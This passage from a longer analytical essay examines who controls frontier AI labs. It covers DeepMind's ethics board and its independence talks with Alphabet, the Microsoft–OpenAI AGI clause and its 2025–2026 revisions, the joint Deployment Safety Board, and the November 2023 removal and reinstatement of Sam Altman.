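He insisted that DeepMind stay in London, and it was planned to operate as a separate entity. A person familiar with the transaction told Hodson that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. If DeepMind ever created AGI, control of the core technology would pass to an Ethics Board. Hassabis later said that the terms of the sale also ruled out military uses of DeepMind's technology.

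On this account, the founders had the right to decide, which is much stronger than a promise that Google would listen to them. Hodson's source believed it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. But the right covered only AGI, which did not exist and has no agreed definition. Google could gain a great deal of power from systems that fell short of AGI, and any dispute over how a system was used would have been preceded by a dispute over whether it was AGI.

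A second source, close to both companies, told Hodson that all three founders sat on the board, but the other members' names were secret. If the founders voted together, they would control a board of five but not a board of seven. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

### What became of the ethics board

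Three years after the sale, the Guardian published *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised*. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* also described DeepMind's efforts to create an independent ethics board as slow. Hodson's sources, by contrast, described a board that already had members. Both accounts could be true, because a board can exist in a contract and have a few members, yet do very little that outsiders can see.

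By 2021 the plan was for an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives to review DeepMind's work, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. It is unclear whether this board replaced the one in the 2014 agreement or existed alongside it. Either way, it could hardly provide the independent check the founders had wanted. Executives who answer to Google's management may raise useful objections, but they are unlikely to block something management is determined to do.

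DeepMind's health division is a better-documented example of weak oversight. Suleyman set it up in 2016 to build Streams, a program that would warn doctors when a patient was deteriorating. Because Streams needed patients' records, he appointed an Independent Review Panel of prominent people from British health care and technology. He also wrote that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services".

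In November 2018 Google announced its own health division, and news followed five days later that DeepMind's would join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice, according to documents from freedom of information requests cited by Hodson. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent, and that the move did not allow Google to use the data in other products. The hospitals thus kept a veto over their own contracts, but the review panel had no veto over the health division's transfer.

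One panel member, Mike Bracken, had resigned a year earlier. Several people familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight, and that Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of non-executive directors. A DeepMind spokesperson had no recollection of this. Julian Huppert, who chaired the panel, argued that its members' freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken had expected. But public criticism restrains a company only if the company minds it. If the anonymous account is right, DeepMind's leaders were also reluctant to give outsiders the kind of formal power they wanted for themselves in dealing with Google.

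### The proposals for independence

DeepMind's managers proposed several options during years of talks. Singh mentions a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. People familiar with the talks said the founders did not think a single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching.

In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have kept some of DeepMind's shares, and its control would have depended on how many. With 49 per cent of the votes, it could no longer have elected the whole board alone, but it would still have received almost half of any dividends. With 60 per cent, it would have kept control, and the founders would have gained little beyond a separate name unless the new charter gave someone else a veto over how the company used its AI.

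British nonprofits are often companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. The members promise to contribute a small sum if the company fails, and they normally appoint its directors. Nobody owns a stake that pays dividends, so Alphabet would have needed a separate contract to use DeepMind's research in its products. Alphabet could have been one of several members, or not a member at all.

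DeepMind's independence would have depended on who chose the first members, who owned the research that Alphabet had already paid for, and what rule applied to very capable systems, such as a requirement that most of the independent directors approve each new use. Even with these terms settled, a nonprofit that relied on Alphabet for nearly all of its money would still have had to keep Alphabet satisfied.

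Power over DeepMind might have stayed in few hands even if it had become independent of Google. Hassabis might have run the laboratory while also sitting on the board that decided what to do with its AGI. Brockman and Sutskever had objected to a structure that could have given Musk lasting control of OpenAI, and the same objection would have applied to DeepMind if its founders had chosen their own supervisors.

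### Why Alphabet could afford to refuse

Google already owned DeepMind, so its ownership didn't change when the negotiations failed. The founders could stay on those terms or leave, but leaving would have meant losing the computers, the software and probably much of the staff.

A hypothetical example shows how much independence DeepMind's founders could have won by threatening to leave. Suppose DeepMind is worth 100 to Alphabet as a wholly owned subsidiary with its team intact, 70 after a partial spin-out, and 40 as a nonprofit that licenses its research to Alphabet. If the founders quit and many researchers follow, what remains is worth 50. Alphabet should refuse the nonprofit even if it is certain the founders would leave, because 50 is more than 40. It should accept the partial spin-out only if it thinks they are more than 60 per cent likely to leave otherwise.

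Alphabet also had some influence over that chance. Part of the founders' payment from the 2014 sale was an earn-out, which depended on their staying for a set period. By early 2019 that period was nearly over, and Hodson estimated that Hassabis's stock was worth about £100 million. A source close to DeepMind said that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' earn-outs by two years. If so, they had to wait longer before they could leave without losing money. The talks may also have given the founders a reason to stay, if they still hoped for independence.

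Money was probably not what kept Hassabis at Google, though. Hodson thought he was unlikely to leave because he cared about money only as a means to his life's work. That work needed computing power that few companies could provide, which made the threat even weaker. He could perhaps have taken his team to Facebook or another large company, but then a different corporation would have controlled the technology.

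The loyalty of Hassabis's staff was still valuable. DeepMind employed hundreds of sought-after researchers, many of whom felt closer to him than to Google, and Google did not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. Google therefore had good reason to pay them well and leave them alone, and in 2019 Hodson judged that it had not interfered much. Most of this benefit came without Google giving up any ownership.

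Alphabet had to keep funding DeepMind while the talks continued. In 2017 DeepMind lost £282 million. It spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, about a quarter of that staff bill. The loss was less than 2 per cent of the roughly $20 billion profit Alphabet had reported for the year before. An independent DeepMind would have found it much harder to cover, and would have needed to replace Alphabet's money or persuade Alphabet to keep paying for a laboratory it no longer controlled.

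Google's motives are harder to establish than its bargaining strength. DeepMind's losses suggest that Google wanted a commercial return, and Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, had a reputation for cutting back unprofitable subsidiaries. But DeepMind also brought prestige, as its Go-playing program, AlphaGo, had beaten one of the world's best players in 2016. DeepMind also said it had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent, though some insiders told Hodson that such claims were overblown.

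Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was interested in AI and sympathetic to Hassabis. DeepMind may have lost its best ally when Sundar Pichai replaced him as head of Alphabet in December 2019. But Page and his co-founder, Sergey Brin, still held a majority of Alphabet's votes, so Page was evidently not sympathetic enough to insist on DeepMind's independence. Public accounts describe DeepMind's reasons for wanting independence in more detail than Alphabet's for refusing. Alphabet may have been protecting a valuable asset, or it may have doubted that a nonprofit board would be more accountable than its own.

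After the talks ended, Suleyman left Google for the investment firm Greylock. His departure is weak evidence of whether a threat to leave could have worked, because Hassabis stayed and, as Silicon UK noted, staff had complained about Suleyman's management style.

### From DeepMind to Google DeepMind

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which took over development of Gemini, Google's main family of models. The merger gave him more influence over Google's products than ever, but made separation much harder. By 2026 he was describing the unit as Google's "AI engine room". Its models ran parts of Google's search engine and an app with more than 950 million monthly users, so spinning the unit out would have meant Google giving another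 organisation control of essential technology.

Operational control then moved away from Hassabis. In June 2025 Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's chief AI architect as well. He reported directly to Pichai in that role, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Kavukcuoglu took charge of the unit.

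Employees saw this as a shift of power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, according to Sen's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), which drew on a colleague's interviews with three current employees and one former one, all unnamed. Peers, in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, thought the change meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. The reporting line that Pichai created in 2025 supports Peers's view, as does Hassabis's message to staff that Gemini had been in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues "for a while". But the employees could also be right that power moved to Mountain View, if the shift began well before the announcement.

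The limit on military use has also come into question. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that Google signed a deal in April 2026 that allows the Pentagon to use its technology, and that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it. Whether the deal breaks any promise from 2014 depends on terms that neither company has published. Since the merger, it has also been difficult to tell DeepMind's technology from Google's.

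### Who decides on releases now

Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini development, frontier research and the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which describes Hassabis's role as advising on models and research. Neither man said whether the chair can stop a release or who gives final approval.

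Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves part of the decision to release a model to committees. Under the February 2025 version, if a model reaches a critical capability level, Google may make it generally available only after a corporate governance body has judged the safeguards adequate. The framework named two Google DeepMind councils and one Google council as examples of bodies that would review the company's response to a dangerous capability. These councils may well contain people who would object to a risky release, but all three belong to the company, and their authority comes from a policy that Google can rewrite. The 2014 agreement was a contract, which Google could not have changed without DeepMind's consent as long as DeepMind's founders were in a position to withhold it.

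Outsiders can criticise Google's decisions but have no vote on them. In August 2025 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Fortune reported. Google is also under commercial pressure to work quickly. When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and OpenAI and Anthropic had released powerful new models, according to Axios. Pichai told staff that they had "to continue to move fast".

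## Microsoft's rights in OpenAI and the dispute over who declares AGI

Alphabet owned DeepMind and could refuse to let it go, whereas Microsoft was a minority investor in OpenAI with no vote on the nonprofit's board. Microsoft's influence came from contracts covering funding, computing power, licences and revenue. Under those contracts, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had done so.

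### Money, cloud and licences

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on 11 May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft was a co-defendant. He said that Microsoft's motives had been commercial from the beginning, and that it had charged OpenAI reduced prices for computing power early on and expected promotional benefits in return.

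The 2023 deal gave Microsoft a large claim on OpenAI's profits, but OpenAI's own board still had the final say over what the company did. Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen documents describing the deal, overstated Microsoft's formal rights when it wrote that Altman's team would effectively hand control of OpenAI to Microsoft until OpenAI had repaid Microsoft's capital and more.

Microsoft had more influence as a supplier. It was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and only it could resell OpenAI's models, which it did through its cloud service, Azure, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* If OpenAI ran short of chips, it could not simply turn to a Microsoft competitor. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate development at Microsoft, said in recorded testimony that the company had received about $9.5 billion in revenue from the relationship.

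Microsoft could also veto any change to its share of OpenAI's future profits. When OpenAI was raising money in 2024, some investors hoped Microsoft would give up part of that share because it made their own stakes less valuable. Holmes, Drew and Koehn reported in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI’s Future Profits* that Microsoft's executives did not want to.

Competition authorities sometimes treat a bundle of rights like this as a form of control. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) explains that a finding of de facto control depends heavily on the facts of each case and leaves regulators and judges a lot of discretion. In one American case, a deal that gave a company an exclusive licence to distribute a television series and a 27.5 per cent commission on the proceeds was examined as a merger. Microsoft's exclusive licence and revenue share were similar in form, but a court might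 not have viewed them the same way.

The crisis of November 2023 showed both the limits and the extent of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Nadella testified that OpenAI's board did not tell him before dismissing Altman, and that he never got a clear explanation. But within days, Microsoft gained leverage by offering to hire OpenAI's staff. According to GeekWire, trial documents name people whom Microsoft executives vetoed, endorsed or suggested for OpenAI's new board. The executives' objections mattered because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computers.

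Microsoft depended on OpenAI too. In April 2022, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he feared Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. In the 1980s, IBM built the personal computer but bought its operating system from Microsoft, which went on to dominate the industry. In January 2023, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on the OpenAI investments. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) quotes Nadella telling the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk".

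### The Deployment Safety Board and the tests in India

The two companies also shared a procedure for deciding whether a model was safe to release. In 2021 they set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was to review a model before its first release if its capabilities crossed certain thresholds. Microsoft described the board in a 2023 policy document and said the companies had used this review for several frontier models, including GPT-4.

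Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said the reviews rarely seemed to slow anything down. He said in a New York Times article, also published by the NZ Herald, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval. He said the board later learned of the tests through reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

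Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this in June 2024, saying that the tests in India had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Kokotajlo's account was second-hand, and OpenAI's employees may have been wrong about the model. But Microsoft's statements leave some questions open. In February 2023 the company told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". It did not say whose models those were, and a test that began in 2020 could have used a newer one by 2022. Shaw's reference to a predecessor of the safety board is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 policy document, which dates the joint board's own processes to 2021. The two statements may use different names for the same body.

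The 2026 trial did not clearly settle the matter. According to The Next Web, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without the safety board's review. OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo about a year after the Bing tests, so the article seems to have merged two incidents and is poor evidence of what Microsoft tested in 2022.

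Users in India appear to have encountered odd behaviour from Bing's chatbot months before Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). Soon after the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft against launching too early (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*).

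If that report is right, OpenAI could advise Microsoft but could not or would not stop it. Microsoft ran both Bing and the computers behind it, so a review before release depended on Microsoft asking for one. Both companies on the safety board also stood to profit from new products.

### How the AGI clause worked

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for commercialising them. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

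The clause let a nonprofit with a public mission take commercial investment without promising its most powerful technology to an investor. It left that technology with OpenAI, whereas DeepMind's 2014 agreement with Google would have passed control of AGI to an ethics board.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and observers saw this as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025). Suppose OpenAI finished a model and another cloud company offered $20 billion for the right to sell it. Microsoft's exclusive licence would prevent the sale unless the model counted as AGI. OpenAI would then have a clear conflict of interest, because it could gain $20 billion by deciding that the model was AGI. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

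OpenAI also had reasons to wait before declaring AGI. It still needed Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft would almost certainly have contested an early declaration. OpenAI could get concessions by threatening to declare AGI, without having to defend the claim in court.

In 2023 the companies agreed on a more measurable test, according to documents that The Information described in December 2024 and Willison quotes. Under this test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. That maximum was about $100 billion.

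This protected Microsoft from losing its licence because of a system with little commercial value. It also made the clause much less useful for OpenAI's mission. A system that outperformed people at most jobs would be AGI under the charter, but perhaps not under the contract if competition from similar systems had pushed prices down and it earned little. A system that earned $100 billion from advertising and programming tools would be AGI under the contract, even if it was useless at most other work and so did not meet the charter's definition.

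A profit target also required judgement. The reported test concerned the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have based a declaration of AGI on a forecast, and Microsoft could have produced a different one. The target may also have risen over time. In Smith's memo, the projected $92 billion return increased by 20 per cent a year from 2025. If the maximum profits in the AGI test rose at the same rate, Microsoft's part alone would have reached about $229 billion after five years.

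OpenAI's nonprofit board was also poorly placed to make the decision independently. Nadella testified that he did not know of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026. If the nonprofit had no technical staff of its own, its board would have had to rely on the for-profit company's researchers to tell it whether they had built AGI.

### The renegotiation of 2024–2025

By 2024 OpenAI wanted to convert its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, which required Microsoft's consent. Lee (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Avoiding a Messy Breakup* that OpenAI also needed more computing power than Microsoft could build. Microsoft wanted to keep its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to the technology.

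The companies also disagreed about what OpenAI already owed Microsoft. Microsoft had hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. The Decoder reported that he had trouble replicating OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations. OpenAI shared technical information selectively, so Microsoft's teams had difficulty understanding methods such as chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in intermediate steps.

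Microsoft threatened to stall the negotiations. According to The Decoder, this would have derailed OpenAI's plans for a stock-market listing while preserving Microsoft's rights to revenue and future profits. OpenAI could threaten to declare AGI. Each threat was also risky for the company making it, because a weakened OpenAI would have reduced the value of Microsoft's investment, and a fight over AGI could have scared off the investors OpenAI needed.

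Delay at first favoured Microsoft because the existing contracts continued by default. But OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. OpenAI therefore had a reason to compromise before the deadline, while Microsoft had a reason to wait until it was close.

The AGI clause probably prolonged the talks, because the two sides could easily disagree about what it was worth. Suppose Microsoft's rights were worth $100 billion, and OpenAI would gain whatever Microsoft lost from a declaration. If Microsoft thought OpenAI had a 10 per cent chance of successfully declaring AGI, it would pay up to $10 billion to remove the clause, but OpenAI would want at least $40 billion to give it up if it put the chance at 40 per cent. OpenAI's researchers knew more about their own progress, but Microsoft had good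 reason to distrust any claim from OpenAI that AGI was close.

One way to resolve the deadlock is to make less depend on the disputed event. If a declaration affected rights worth only $20 billion, the same estimates would make the clause worth $2 billion to Microsoft and $8 billion to OpenAI. The gap would shrink from $30 billion to $6 billion, and other parts of the deal could cover it more easily. The final agreement broadly followed this approach, though neither company has said it reasoned this way.

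On 11 September 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a non-binding memorandum of understanding in a joint statement that gave no terms (Microsoft, 2025). They announced a binding agreement on 28 October, at the same time as OpenAI's recapitalisation.

### The October 2025 agreement

Microsoft holds about 27 per cent of OpenAI's new public benefit corporation, worth roughly $135 billion, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, from Microsoft (2025). OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times what Microsoft had invested by 2023. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. It also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies.

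Investors had worried about how long the partnership would last. In a research note quoted in Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025), the bank BNP Paribas said the deal removed that uncertainty. Another analyst quoted in the article noted that Azure would have to compete for more of OpenAI's business.

OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a verified declaration would no longer have cut it off from the most powerful systems. Verification would still have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. It might also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was due to last through 2030 at the latest.

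OpenAI still had a strong financial interest in the answer. If, for example, it had annual sales of $50 billion and owed Microsoft a fifth of them, a verified declaration of AGI would have saved it $10 billion a year.

### Can a panel settle what counts as AGI?

The panel did weaken OpenAI's threat. If it had a one-in-five chance of approving a premature declaration, declaring AGI a year early in the same example would have been worth an average of $2 billion to OpenAI instead of $10 billion, before counting the embarrassment of being turned down. The panel would also have made it harder for Microsoft to dismiss a genuine declaration as self-serving.

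How well this worked would have depended on who sat on the panel and what they were asked to decide. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, criteria or definition of AGI. In a joint podcast, Altman and Nadella showed that they had no shared definition or timeline.

If each company could reject nominees, either could block the panel from forming. OpenAI would prefer experts with a low threshold for AGI, and Microsoft would prefer a high one. They could agree on neutral experts, as parties to commercial arbitration often do, but they would have to choose them before either knew how soon a declaration was likely. Once a declaration was imminent, a vacant seat could be worth billions to Microsoft, because OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel reached a verdict.

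A contractual definition of AGI would matter even more. Under the $100 billion profit test, experts would mostly be judging a financial forecast, while under the charter's definition they would have to compare a system with people across thousands of jobs. Independent experts can decide only whether a system meets the test the companies chose. The companies said in February 2026 that the contract contained a definition. A precise definition would mean that much of the bargaining was already over, while a vague one would leave the panel to settle the companies' disagreement.

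Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were reluctant to be specific. According to The Decoder, they said they wanted to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would "define what that means" at that point. In August 2025 Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term".

Under the published terms, the panel could verify a declaration of AGI by OpenAI but could not make one itself. It protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too soon, but could do nothing if OpenAI built AGI and did not announce it. OpenAI might have stayed silent to avoid public alarm or new regulation, and Microsoft would have had no financial reason to complain, because its exclusive rights would have continued. No one in the procedure represented the public's interest in knowing.

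### What changed in April 2026

When OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon on 27 February 2026, it issued a joint statement with Microsoft to reassure investors and customers that the two companies' agreement still stood. They said the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026).

The companies amended the agreement exactly two months later. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published the same terms on 27 April, and neither mentioned AGI or the panel. The table compares Microsoft's rights under the two agreements.

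| Microsoft's rights | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models and products | Through 2032, including after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive licence | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Exclusive hosting of OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models | Until AGI | OpenAI may use any cloud |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
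| Access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Computing limits on AGI that Microsoft builds with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The companies wrote that the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean the AGI clause was dead, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion. Siegler, a technology commentator, wrote that a date, 2032, had replaced it.

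They are right about the main commercial terms, none of which now depends on AGI. But the companies did not say they had abolished the panel. If the October terms on research methods still apply, a declaration of AGI verified by the panel before the end of 2030 would end Microsoft's access to those methods. That could matter a great deal to Microsoft, which is trying to build its own frontier models.

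Both sides gained from dropping the old terms. Foley (2026) noted in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Microsoft has now formally allowed OpenAI to offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI cannot end its payments to Microsoft by declaring AGI. The Next Web argued that Microsoft could give up exclusivity because it had launched three models of its own.

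OpenAI's products must still ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Foley read this exception as applying when Microsoft is either unable or unwilling, but the companies' wording literally requires both. Microsoft might therefore be able to delay a launch on other clouds while it works on supporting a product it cannot yet run.

Microsoft and OpenAI ended most of their dispute over AGI by abandoning the 2019 clause's original purpose of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence. They still haven't agreed on what AGI is. If OpenAI builds it before the end of 2032, Microsoft will have a licence to use it. In October 2025 Microsoft said such use would come with "appropriate safety guardrails", but neither company has said publicly who would decide which guardrails are appropriate.

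## The dismissal and return of Sam Altman, November 2023

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's nonprofit board, so it could not block the directors from dismissing Sam Altman. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed him as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four were giving up their seats.

### A board with three empty seats

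The nonprofit had nine directors at the start of 2023. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd left during the year, and six remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI, and Brockman chaired the board. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These three held no equity in OpenAI, according to OpenAI (2023).

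All six directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, which was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit that directors must serve a nonprofit with care, loyalty and fidelity to its mission, and may dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Musk's lawyers had paid Schizer at least $300,000, but this part of his testimony was conventional. On his account, the directors could put the mission ahead of the value of the company's shares.

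The directors also chose new board members themselves, but could not agree on whom to add. The New York Times reported that month that the board had vetted four candidates for one seat without choosing any. The board had three insiders and three outsiders, so a single appointment could give either group a majority, and neither had much reason to compromise.

The empty seats helped Altman's critics. Dismissing him took four votes on a board of six, and they had exactly four. A board of nine would have required five. If the board had filled two of the vacancies with Altman's supporters, four votes would have been only half of an eight-member board.

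Musk's and OpenAI's lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever under oath on 1 October 2025, and selected pages are online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it was not feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a series of rapid departures for various reasons.

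In October 2023 Toner published an article that, as Sutskever recalled, praised the rival developer Anthropic. He thought this was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If she had left, the three OpenAI executives would have held a majority, with three of the five remaining seats. She stayed, and in November Sutskever voted with her to dismiss Altman.

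### From Friday to Tuesday

In its announcement on 17 November, the board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no example. It named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". Brockman also lost his board seat, but the directors expected him to stay at the company and report to Murati. He resigned as president instead, according to the Daily Journal, an Indiana newspaper.

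Sutskever had not expected OpenAI's employees to feel strongly either way. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner answered that it would be consistent.

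That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. Under the proposal Sutskever described, Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who help lead Anthropic, joined a call with the board, expressed excitement and raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all.

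OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, hinted in her questions that Toner had a conflict of interest. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as had Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. These ties show that they moved in the same circles, but Eddy's questions produced no evidence that Toner stood to gain from a merger. The proposal also had a practical attraction for the board, because Anthropic had experienced leaders who could have replaced Altman.

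The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, making him OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

On Monday Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America recounted. Meanwhile, OpenAI's employees were signing a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors brought Altman back and stepped down. More than 750 signed, according to a summary of *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. That was roughly 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff of about 770. Sutskever signed too. He testified in May 2026 that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026).

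His change of mind did not cost the board its majority. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still have outvoted him by three to one.

On Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Neither Altman nor Brockman got a seat. The new board promised an independent review of what had happened. Murati returned to her old job. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

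Altman and Taylor confirmed these terms in messages to the staff. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer. He also thanked Microsoft's leaders, who had been "ready to welcome all of us if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

Altman took part in discussions about who would supervise him. In November 2023, Microsoft executives discussed candidates for OpenAI's new board in a text thread that included him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded with a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, GeekWire reported. Microsoft had a competitive reason to reject someone with Greene's background, regardless of how well she might have served as a nonprofit director.

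### The directors' grounds

The directors' main document was a 52-page memo by Sutskever. He had already told D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner about his concerns when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the memo's first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the right response was "termination".

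He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, using email that disappears after reading, because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "just find a way" to make the board's discussions "disappear". He also wrote a critical memo about Brockman.

Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo claimed that Altman's former employer, Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati after she had spoken with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but did not check it with Lightcap. He also did not check a claim about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, and said it had not occurred to him to do so.

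The same weakness affected the allegation most closely related to safety. In the memo, Sutskever accused Altman of misleading Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review by the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft. According to Murati, Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's legal staff thought no review was needed. Sutskever never spoke to the lawyer concerned, Jason Kwon, and in 2025 he did not know whether the review had taken place. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but he did not say that his view of Altman had changed.

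He did have some first-hand evidence. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Eddy asked whether he would call that lying, his lawyer objected before he answered. A manager can give two people conflicting assurances to deceive them, to avoid a quarrel, or because he has changed his mind.

Murati made similar complaints in recorded testimony that the jury heard on 6 May 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she was worried that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Futurism's *Under Oath* (2026) reproduces a reporter's notes on her answers. When asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "not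 always". She also said he had undermined her and set executives against each other.

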